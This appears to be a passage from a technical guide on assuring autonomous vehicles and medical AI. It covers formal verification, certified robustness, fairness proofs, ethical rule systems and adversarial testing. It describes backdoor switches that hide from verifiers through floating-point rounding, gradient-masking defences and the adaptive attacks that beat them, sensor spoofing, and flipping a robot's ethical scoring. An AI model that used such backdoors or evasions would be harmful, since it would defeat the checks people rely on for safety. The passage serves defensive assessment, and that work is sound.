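One benchmark resembles the pedestrian detector more closely. It requires proof that, after any change within the limit, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 problems. However, the images measured 52 by 52 pixels, and a high-definition camera frame has about 770 times as many pixels. The benchmark's designers had also replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network.

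#### Can an assessor trust the verifier?

A verifier is software and can have bugs. The competition's organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Of the 1,135 incorrect answers, 955 came from Agate, an early prototype whose developer blames a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The published totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are not a count of soundness errors. The winner had one incorrect answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

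False proofs can also escape detection. The organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for the winner, and received full marks. The designers had already removed most images on which a standard attack could succeed, so a false proof there would be hard to expose. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, though it may be better at this type of network.

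Vibecheck, the tool in second place, had no incorrect answers in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. An assessor who doesn't want to trust either the assistant or the developers could ask for a proof that a small, independent program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, running two unrelated verifiers on the same claim is a reasonable precaution.

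#### The price in accuracy

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to make more mistakes on ordinary images. The competition report gives figures for classifiers trained with a leading method. One of them correctly classified 83.54% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The verifier proved it right and robust to changes of up to two grey levels per value on 66.04% of images. A similar network correctly classified 57.19% of unaltered images, and was proved right and robust to changes of up to eight levels on 35.49%.

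These figures are far below what the robotaxi needs. The company's illustrative limit allows an attack to make the detector miss at most 1% of any group, so a proof must cover at least 99% of each group's encounters to support it. The uncovered images aren't necessarily vulnerable, since the verifier may have run out of time, but the proof doesn't guarantee the detector's behavior on them.

Each proof covers every attack within the allowed range of changes to one image, but the company can't know in advance who will cross the road, so it also needs statistics to extend its results to real encounters. If it proves robustness for all of 300 independent images of wheelchair users, it can claim with 95% confidence that the same proof would succeed for at least 99% of similar images. If the true rate were below 99%, the chance of all 300 proofs succeeding would be less than 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

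### The proved network and the one in the car

Verifiers usually analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. The computer in a car rounds numbers, and its result can depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, a common number format, calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1.

A malicious developer could use this difference as a switch by adding the calculation to the pedestrian detector and making the network behave normally when the result is 1 and ignore pedestrians when it is 0. A verifier that correctly bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic would prove it safe, but the network would still fail in the car. Szász and colleagues built networks with similar switches, triggered by the precision or order of the calculations, and misled every verifier they tested.

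Accidental rounding differences are usually tiny, so a proof with a comfortable margin should still hold for most of them. The deliberate switch is a supply-chain attack, so the company needs both a proof and evidence about who could change the network. It could also use fixed-point arithmetic, which lets engineers put a firm limit on the rounding error, or at least test the network on the same hardware and software that the cars use.

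### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network, so it works on much larger ones. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability of the most common answer and *p*<sub>B</sub> that of the runner-up. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the answer stays the same for every change with an L2 size below:

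*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula works because two similar images look almost the same once they are covered in noise. If an attacker makes a change of size *d*, the noisy copies shift by *d*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) by *d*/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>) by the same amount. Setting the two results equal and solving for *d* gives *R*, the size of change at which the runner-up could become as likely as the top class.

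With σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, *R* is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three-quarters of one grey level.

A printed pattern is far outside this limit. If a patch of 50 by 50 pixels changes each of its 7,500 values by 0.5, the L2 size of the change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43. The guarantee covers changes of 0.5 to only five values, which is less than two pixels. To raise *R* to 43, the company would have to increase σ to about 19, and that much noise would hide any pedestrian in the images.

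The company also has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies produce the same answer, it can claim a radius of about 1.23 with 99.9% confidence. If all of 100,000 copies did, the radius would rise only to about 1.9. The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, so the taxi would have to run the network many times on every camera frame. The hospital has more time, since a delay of a minute rarely matters in an X-ray queue.

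A radius this small may still be useful in the hospital. An attacker on its network could replace a whole X-ray, but a radiologist might notice that it shows a different patient's ribs, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep the changes slight. The company can therefore use a certificate to support a claim about hidden alterations, as long as the case deals with obvious ones separately.

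### Certificates for patches

Another kind of certificate assumes a limit on where an attacker can change the image, rather than on how much the pixel values can change. It covers any pattern that fits within a square of a stated size, wherever the square appears in the image, so it is much better suited to attacks that use a pattern printed on a coat.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal presented in 2022, does this for image classifiers by covering parts of the image with blank masks. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a set of 36 masks, each 79 by 79 pixels, ensures that at least one mask completely covers a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, wherever it is.

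1. The system classifies the image once under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every other mask in turn.
3. If the answer under the first mask never changes, the system returns it. If no mask passes this test, the system returns the majority answer.

To certify an unaltered image, the company checks that the classifier is right under each mask alone and each pair of masks, which takes 36 + 630 = 666 runs. If it is, no patch of that size can change the final answer. When a mask covers the patch, the classifier gives the right answer whichever second mask the system adds. A wrong answer can't pass the test in the third step, because one of the added masks will cover the patch and the classifier will then give the right answer.

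On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser was right on 83.9% of ordinary images and certifiably right on 62.1%, for square patches covering 2% of the image (about 32 by 32 pixels). The patch in the example covers 5%, and two of the masks used against it can together hide a quarter of the image, so the certified share would probably be lower.

Detectors are harder to certify because one mask may completely cover a small pedestrian. ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2023, hides different parts of the image in turn and combines the boxes it finds in what remains. It can certify that a patch won't make the detector miss a particular object, but only if enough of the object stays visible.

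This condition may put children at a disadvantage. A board 40 centimetres square covers about 15% of a rectangle around an adult who is 1.8 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide, but a third of the rectangle around a child who is 1.2 metres tall and 0.4 metres wide. The detector can see less of the child, so the company should expect to certify fewer images of children. A lower speed near schools would also help, because children would appear larger by the time the car has to brake.

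### Proving that a decision is fair

Some fairness requirements have the same mathematical form as robustness. The simplest is that changing a protected attribute, such as sex, never changes the decision. Suppose the hospital adds a small model that uses two measurements, *u* and *v*, each between 0 and 1, and the patient's sex *a*, coded as 0 or 1. It calls a patient urgent if this illustrative score is at least 0.5:

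score = 0.6*u* + 0.3 × ReLU(*v* − 0.5 + 0.2*a*)

Changing *a* from 0 to 1 raises the input to the ReLU by 0.2, so it raises the score by at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If a patient's score with *a* = 0 is below 0.44 or at least 0.5, the decision is therefore the same for either sex. Between those values, it may differ. A patient with *u* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.9 scores 0.48 with *a* = 0 and 0.54 with *a* = 1, so the model classes the patient as urgent only when *a* = 1. This pair of inputs disproves the general claim and gives the developers a specific case in which the model is unfair.

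Verifiers can do the same analysis on networks with many more neurons. Fairify, which Biswas and Rajan published in 2023, divides the possible people into smaller sets and tries to prove fairness or find a counterexample in each. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier NNV also supports fairness properties, though the 2026 competition had no fairness benchmark. Unlike the old file format, the competition's new one can express claims that compare two runs of the same network, which should make it easier to include fairness problems in future.

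#### People with similar data

A second requirement is that similar people receive the same decision. Almost no useful model can meet this requirement for everyone, because only a model that gives everyone the same decision would pass. If the score varies continuously and the model classes some patients as urgent and others as not urgent, two patients with nearly identical data can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

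Developers can weaken the requirement by proving it only around particular people, which is the same task as proving robustness around an image. Or they can prove that similar people's scores never differ by more than, say, 0.05, and then send everyone near the threshold to a doctor. In both cases somebody has to define "similar", which a verifier cannot do. An age difference of ten years may be irrelevant for one disease and decisive for another.

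#### When the attribute isn't an input

A model that never receives a protected attribute passes the first test automatically. The X-ray tool passes because it has no "pacemaker" input that could change the ranking, but the pacemaker is visible in the image and may reduce the model's accuracy. A model may also use other data as a substitute for the attribute, such as patients' postcodes in place of their ethnicity.

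For images, developers can use a second network that generates pictures and lets them vary the attribute. Peychev and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to certify that changing features such as skin tone in images of faces would not change a classifier's decision. The competition has 21 problems with a similar structure, in which a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and another network estimates that distance. The winner solved 20 of them. For the robotaxi, a generator could draw the same person walking and in a wheelchair, and a verifier could prove that the detector finds both. The proof would cover only the generator's pictures, so if the generator draws every wheelchair from the side, the proof would not cover wheelchair users who face the car.

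Group measures, such as equal miss rates, depend on how common each kind of person and situation is, so a verifier can prove them only for a stated model of the population. The company can usually learn more by measuring miss rates on a well-chosen sample, because a wrong model would make the proof misleading.

### Unequal protection from attacks

Groups with the same miss rate on ordinary images can have very different protection against small changes to the input. Suppose a smoothed classifier recognises both an adult on foot and a wheelchair user. When noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 is added to the images, it is right 99% of the time for the adult and 80% for the wheelchair user, and all its other answers are "no person". An ordinary accuracy test counts both as correct, but the certified radius is 1.16 for the adult and 0.42 for the wheelchair user.

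In 2021, Nanda and colleagues reported such differences in real models and called them robustness bias. They found that inputs from some groups, including groups defined by race or sex in sets of face images, were easier to push across a classifier's decision boundary than inputs from others. Recognising pedestrians is a different task from classifying faces, so the robotaxi company has a reason to check for a gap but can't estimate its size from these results.

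Making a model more robust can widen the gaps in its accuracy between classes. Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks recognised 93% of cars but only 65% of cats in ordinary images, and 67% of cars but only 17% of cats under attack. Ordinary training produced much smaller gaps. The likely cause is that training for robustness requires the model to leave a margin around every example, which is harder for examples that already resemble another class. This applies to people too, since a person partly hidden behind a wheelchair may resemble the background more than a person standing upright does.

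The company should therefore report the certified share for each group alongside the ordinary miss rate. If robust training lowers one group's risk under attack but raises another's ordinary miss rate, engineers alone shouldn't decide whether to accept this trade-off. Representatives of the affected groups need both figures, because attacks may be rare while ordinary crossings happen every day.

### Which ethical requirements a proof can reach

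The company's ethical argument contained four illustrative claims about attacks. Proofs about the detector can help with only one of them, as the table shows.

| Claim | What a proof about a network can contribute |
|---|---|
| No attack keeps taxis out of a district for more than two hours. | Nothing, because the attack targets booking and routing |
| The detector misses at most 1% of any group during an attack. | A guarantee for particular images and a stated type of change |
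| Passengers can stop the car and get out, even if an attacker controls its screens. | Nothing, because the button and door release work without the network |
| No affected group could reasonably reject the deployment. | Figures for the discussion, but no judgement about what is reasonable |

In their 2020 TIGARS overview, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that robustness around individual inputs is not evidence that the whole system is robust. They also suspect that some vision models can never be verified against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the main difficulty remains that nobody can write "every image of a wheelchair user" as a set of pixel values, so verifiers still prove claims about small sets of inputs around collected images.

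The sets of inputs that a proof covers can be very small in physical terms. One competition benchmark covers movements of a robot's camera as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a taxi at 40 km/h travels in about a millionth of a second. The competition's winner solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems.

Proofs can sometimes support requirements about honesty. The sentence benchmark includes questions from people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, and medical questions that could lead to harmful advice. In each problem, the verifier tries to prove that a small classifier recognises a sentence throughout a box of numbers around its rephrased versions. The classifier could then trigger a truthful or safe answer. The winner disproved 662 of the 1,080 claims. Because the verifier searches the whole box, some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. Even when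 a proof succeeds, somebody may rephrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

Consent, dignity and the fair sharing of benefits are as hard to express in a formula as they are to measure. A company could prove that the software never starts a trip unless the consent box is ticked, but passengers might still not have understood what they agreed to.

When a proof does address a requirement, the assurance case should claim only what the proof shows. A hypothetical claim might read, "For 1,412 of 1,500 test images of wheelchair users, no pattern within a square of 40 by 40 pixels can make the detector miss the person." An assessor can check every part of that claim and see that the other 88 images, or 5.9%, have no guarantee. That is well above the 1% limit, so the company would have to find other evidence about those images or improve the detector.

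## Proving that decision rules are followed

A self-driving taxi can detect a pedestrian correctly and still hit them if its planner doesn't brake. The planner is easier to verify than the detector because engineers can write its rules explicitly, such as "brake if a person is in the taxi's path", whereas nobody can define a wheelchair user in pixel values. A proof can show that the planner follows such rules in every situation the engineers have modelled, but not that the rules are good or that the taxi has perceived its situation correctly.

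### Checking every path through a program

A model checker explores every state that a program can reach and checks whether any of them breaks a stated requirement. If one does, it reports the steps that led there. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) uses this method to show that a software agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, describes a prototype for unmanned aircraft.

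The agent has beliefs (information about the world that may be wrong), long-term aims, and intentions it is currently pursuing. Programmers supply its normal plans, which obey the rules of the air. If no plan applies, or the current one has failed, the agent requests new options from a separate route planner. The planner labels each option with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent compares the labels.

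In general, the researchers rank harm to people as most serious, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. They replace this list with specific concerns for each phase of flight. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead.

| Option | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
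| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent compares the most serious concern of each option and turns left. If two options tie, it compares their lesser concerns. In another scenario, fuel runs low and the agent can land on an empty road or in a field with power lines. Both options risk damaging critical infrastructure, but the agent chooses the road because landing in the field also risks hitting objects on the ground.

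The proofs concern a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on and the agent has already turned right, as the rules require, without success. It can turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing. The model checker let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so it covered every order in which these plans might succeed or fail. It proved four properties, which together mean that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

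Those four properties would still hold if the agent tried an emergency landing before returning to base, because both options risk hitting an aircraft. The landing is worse because it also endangers things on the ground. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice. An assessor should therefore read the exact properties and not just their summary.

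The proofs also assume that the designers know every context in advance, that the aircraft is in only one at a time, and that the route planner's labels are correct. The prototype used options written by hand for each scenario, so it was not tested with a real route planner. The method treats a concern as either violated or not, so a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person counts as much as a near certainty. Dennis and colleagues leave open how well the method would scale.

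Someone also has to check the ranking itself, because an agent can follow its policy perfectly and still make the wrong choice. The paper's program for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse, apparently by mistake, with the manned aircraft at 1 and the agent's own aircraft at 4. An agent that ran this program would continue straight towards the manned aircraft.

Later work extends the approach to other kinds of decision. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) verified a component that predicts the outcomes of a robot's possible actions before selecting one. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) models risk-based ethical decisions as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between states under fixed rules. It also describes a way to judge the decision rules themselves, by comparing a machine's choice in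 a dilemma with an ethicist's.

*Formal Raising* (October 2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, using adjustable priorities to resolve conflicts. It describes a method by Ghosh and Smith that allows for changing surroundings and several agents, with an unmanned aircraft as the test case. It also cites work by Priya and Rao, who applied automated proof to loan predictions and to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

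### Ranking the rules of the road

Driving rules often conflict, and a car can break them to different degrees. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. The method scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks each rule, with 0 for full compliance. The score for a speed limit might be the time the car spends above it. For collisions with people, the score might be the energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

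A rulebook ranks these rules by priority. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y* does, *x* breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. Suppose the taxi cannot stop before hitting an obstacle in its lane, and the opposite lane is empty. Swerving breaks the rule against crossing a double line, but staying in lane breaks the higher-ranked rule against collisions, so the taxi swerves.

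The ranking can be incomplete, which lets a regulator fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. A manufacturer can rank rules that the regulator left unranked, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes can reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook. An assessor who has approved the regulator's version therefore only needs to check that the manufacturer made only these kinds of changes. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

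Strict ranking causes a problem if the top rule is to minimise risk to people. Cutting that risk by one in a billion would then outweigh every lower rule, including the rule to get passengers to their destinations, so the taxi would never leave the depot. One solution is to give the top rule a score of 0 whenever the risk is below an agreed limit.

### Sharing risk between road users

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a limit of this kind and also consider how to divide the risk below it. Their planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to each road user. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts how others will move. The estimate of harm depends on factors such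 as speed, mass, angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The researchers deliberately exclude age and gender.

The planner rejects paths above the maximum acceptable risk as long as an acceptable one exists. It then chooses the path with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and progress. The risk cost is:

*J*<sub>risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

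Each *w* is a weight that someone has to choose. *J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk to all road users, and *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between any two of them. *J*<sub>M</sub> is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ that keeps improbable harms from dominating the total. *J*<sub>R</sub> reduces the weight given to people responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

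The table applies the formula to a taxi overtaking a cyclist. The figures are illustrative, with all weights equal to 1, γ = 10 and nobody at fault.

| Path | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | *J*<sub>B</sub> | *J*<sub>E</sub> | *J*<sub>M</sub> | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 1% × 0.1 = 0.001 | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.0010 | 0.0080 |
| Wide pass | 4% × 0.1 = 0.004 | 1% × 0.4 = 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0041 |

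The planner chooses the wide pass, even though the average risk is a third higher. If the company raised *w*<sub>B</sub> to 6, the planner would choose the close pass. Much of the ethical judgement therefore lies in choosing the weights, and Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on them.

The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the risk to the automated car was similar.

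The simulated accidents gave weaker support. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility term.

The equal weights used in these tests can make the planner raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose a cyclist's risk is 0.004 on two paths, while the passenger's is 0.001 on one and 0.003 on the other. The average and equality terms add up to 0.0055 on the first path and 0.0045 on the second. If nothing else differs, the planner chooses the path with the lower total, which triples the passenger's risk. Setting *w*<sub>B</sub> to more than twice *w*<sub>E</sub> prevents this for any number of road users. Few claims about fairness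 can be proved completely, but engineers can prove this one from the formula.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a newer planner that can minimise risk from either the automated car's perspective or that of any other road user. The robotaxi company could use a similar method to look for manoeuvres that seem safe for the taxi but expose a cyclist to high risk.

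### Should the rules choose between victims?

Censi and colleagues tested a rulebook in a situation where a collision was certain. They gave a planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way, colliding at a higher speed than in the first case.

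Censi and colleagues describe dilemmas of this kind as "something to solve in a split second", so the specification has to cover them. They want the public to debate the priorities that concern safety and liability, instead of leaving them to engineers. The European Commission's expert group treats dilemmas as a limit case of risk management, and Geisslinger and colleagues adopt this view. The main question is then how much risk each person faces in ordinary driving, which depends on choices such as how much room the taxi leaves for a cyclist. A fleet makes that choice thousands of times a day and may almost never have to choose between two certain victims.

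I find the risk-based view more useful for writing requirements, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. When no acceptable path remains, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner ignores comfort and progress and picks the path with the lowest risk cost, so the weights determine who gets hit. Because the planner ignores age, it underestimates the risk to a child if an impact at a given speed injures children more often than adults. Driving more slowly near schools would reduce that risk without ranking victims by age.

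The requirements should not rank victims by personal features. The German ethics commission ruled out such rankings for unavoidable accidents, and a detector that misses some children can't be relied on to judge people's ages. But the requirements should state what the taxi does when every option is bad, for example that it brakes as hard as possible and doesn't mount the pavement. The software will do something anyway, and a stated rule at least gives an assessor something to test.

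### A safe distance that engineers can prove

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to guarantee that an automated car never causes an accident, though others may still crash into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye from five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind", and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Another rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing a different one. This rule would stop the car in Censi and colleagues' experiment from swerving into the other vehicle.

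For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is:

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*<sub>accel</sub>ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*<sub>accel</sub>)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at *b*<sub>max</sub> while the rear car accelerates at *a*<sub>accel</sub> until it reacts, then brakes at only *b*<sub>min</sub>.

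Suppose the taxi and the car in front both travel at 15 m/s. The taxi takes 0.5 seconds to react, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at its minimum rate of 4 m/s². The front car brakes at its maximum rate of 8 m/s². The taxi covers 7.5 + 0.25 metres before it reacts, reaching 16 m/s, and another 16²/8 = 32 metres while braking. The front car stops in 15²/16 = 14.1 metres. The required gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

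The proof works by induction. While the gap is safe, there can be no collision. As soon as it becomes unsafe, the taxi must react within 0.5 seconds and brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the formula ensures that it has enough room to stop. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving objects. The researchers also transferred the proof from the mathematical model to executable code. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, where cars must not drive aggressively but may drive assertively. Engineers can then derive the consequences of these rules without modelling the cars' physics.

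The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the taxi may hit it. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove the need for this limit, but it would increase the gap to 39.75 metres and make the taxi a nuisance in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

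IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers of models such as RSS must consider. It doesn't prescribe a particular model. IEEE has also published guidance on choosing values, and lists a 2025 amendment to the standard as pending publication. The standard doesn't cover perception errors or guarantee that the whole system is safe.

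#### When the measured gap is wrong

Suppose an attacker spoofs the taxi's distance sensor so that it reads 30 metres when the true gap is 20. The measured gap exceeds the required 25.7 metres, so the taxi satisfies the rule, although it is 5.7 metres too close. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the taxi responds exactly as the formula assumes, the taxi hits it at about 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h. The proof is still correct because it concerns the measured gap that the planner receives.

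The company could restore the guarantee by adding a margin for error. If it can show that the sensor is never wrong by more than 10 metres, it can require a measured gap of at least 35.7 metres. But an attacker can choose the size of the error, so the company needs separate evidence for the 10-metre limit.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. If each system misses an object once in 10,000 times and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million times. That calculation does not hold if an attacker can deceive both systems at once.

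Proofs about decisions do not show that the system's information is correct. Dennis and colleagues' agent makes the best choice according to its beliefs, and Geisslinger and colleagues' planner cannot protect a cyclist whom the detector has missed. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers full verification unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because components such as neural networks don't work with explicit rules. Claims in the assurance case should therefore include their conditions, for example: "If the measured gap is within one metre of the true gap and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the taxi will not hit it from behind." A separate claim should cover whether the measurement is that accurate, including during an attack.

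### Changing one line of code

An attacker can also change the decision rules instead of tampering with the sensors. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) gave a small humanoid robot a program that predicts the results of five possible actions and scores them. A second robot stood in for a human who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which would bring a reward. The ethical robot had this information, and when the "human" headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed to the right one.

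Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line that calculates the score. When they counted only the robot's own reward, it went to the correct button and ignored the "human". When they put a minus sign in front of the "human's" score, the robot pointed to the wrong button whenever the "human" was heading for the right one. The experiment used two robots in a small arena, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to attack a commercial car. But any machine that can predict what will help people has the same underlying problem, because it can use that ability to harm them.

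Anyone with access to the rules in this section can reverse or weaken them just as easily. Changing the taxi's minimum braking from 4 to 8 m/s² in the RSS formula cuts the required gap from 25.7 to 9.7 metres, although the brakes are no better. The company therefore has to protect the ranks, weights and parameters as carefully as the program that uses them, and repeat the proof whenever any of them changes.

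Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots confirm their rules with a secure server and disabling any robot that fails the check. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop determined hackers or unethical designers. For a taxi fleet, it would also create a weakness, because an attacker who blocked the connection could stop every car. A digitally signed rule file that each taxi checks for itself would avoid this problem. However, a signature shows only who approved the rules, and the company might approve bad ones. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent misuse and that regulation backed by law is needed.

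The company can also make its proofs more sensitive to tampering by checking the planner against a requirement that someone else wrote. Proving only that the taxi follows its ranking would not reveal that an attacker had reversed the ranking. But the reversal would violate a requirement such as "the taxi never risks hitting a person when another available path risks only damage to the taxi", and a model checker can show the steps that lead to the violation.

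## Testing by attack, and what the results can show

Proofs can't yet show that the robotaxi's detector will withstand patterns printed on real coats, so the company also has to attack its own system. The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how hard the testers tried and which results they kept.

### Planning the campaign

The testers should write down the claim and the threat model before they see any results. For the taxi, the claim is the 1% limit on misses in any group, and the threat model is the attacker with £2,000, a month and about 50 passing taxis. They should also fix in advance the number of tests, the definition of a miss and when testing will stop. Otherwise a team can keep testing until it gets a good result. A detector that misses exactly 1% of pedestrians has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a miss. If the team ran 14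 such campaigns, it would probably have at least one without a miss to report.

The attacker in this threat model doesn't know the company's network, but the testers should also attack with full knowledge of it. If even these attacks fail, the company doesn't have to rely on secrecy. If the testers succeed only with inside knowledge, the assurance case must include evidence that the network's parameters will stay secret.

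The testers should keep the pattern, conditions and software version for every successful attack, so that engineers can rerun them all on each new version. A clean result shows that old faults haven't returned, but it is poor evidence of the overall miss rate because the engineers built the new version with those attacks in mind. To estimate that rate, they need new attacks that weren't used in making the repairs.

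### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that someone builds after the defence is complete, knowing how it works and limited only by the threat model. Suppose the company adds a filter that smooths away patches of sharp contrast in the camera image. The patterns from last year's tests will probably fail, but an adaptive attacker would look for a softer pattern that the filter does not change.

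Many attacks on image models follow the gradient, a set of numbers that show how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's score. The attack changes the image slightly in the most damaging direction, brings the image back within the permitted limit and repeats, perhaps 1,000 times. A defence can block this search without making the model any safer. For example, if a detector rounds its score to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A larger change that takes the score from 0.8 to 0.3 may still exist, and an attacker can look for it using the gradient of the unrounded score. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

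Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and it has misled many of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that other researchers quickly disproved most papers that proposed defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then described successful attacks on all 13 defences it examined from leading machine learning conferences, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. The developers of 12 of the defences accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

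AutoAttack, an automated set of four attacks, has since made weak testing easier to avoid. It has fixed settings and checks whether its attacks have stopped making progress, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains. Many models that had seemed reliable did much worse under this stricter testing, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026).

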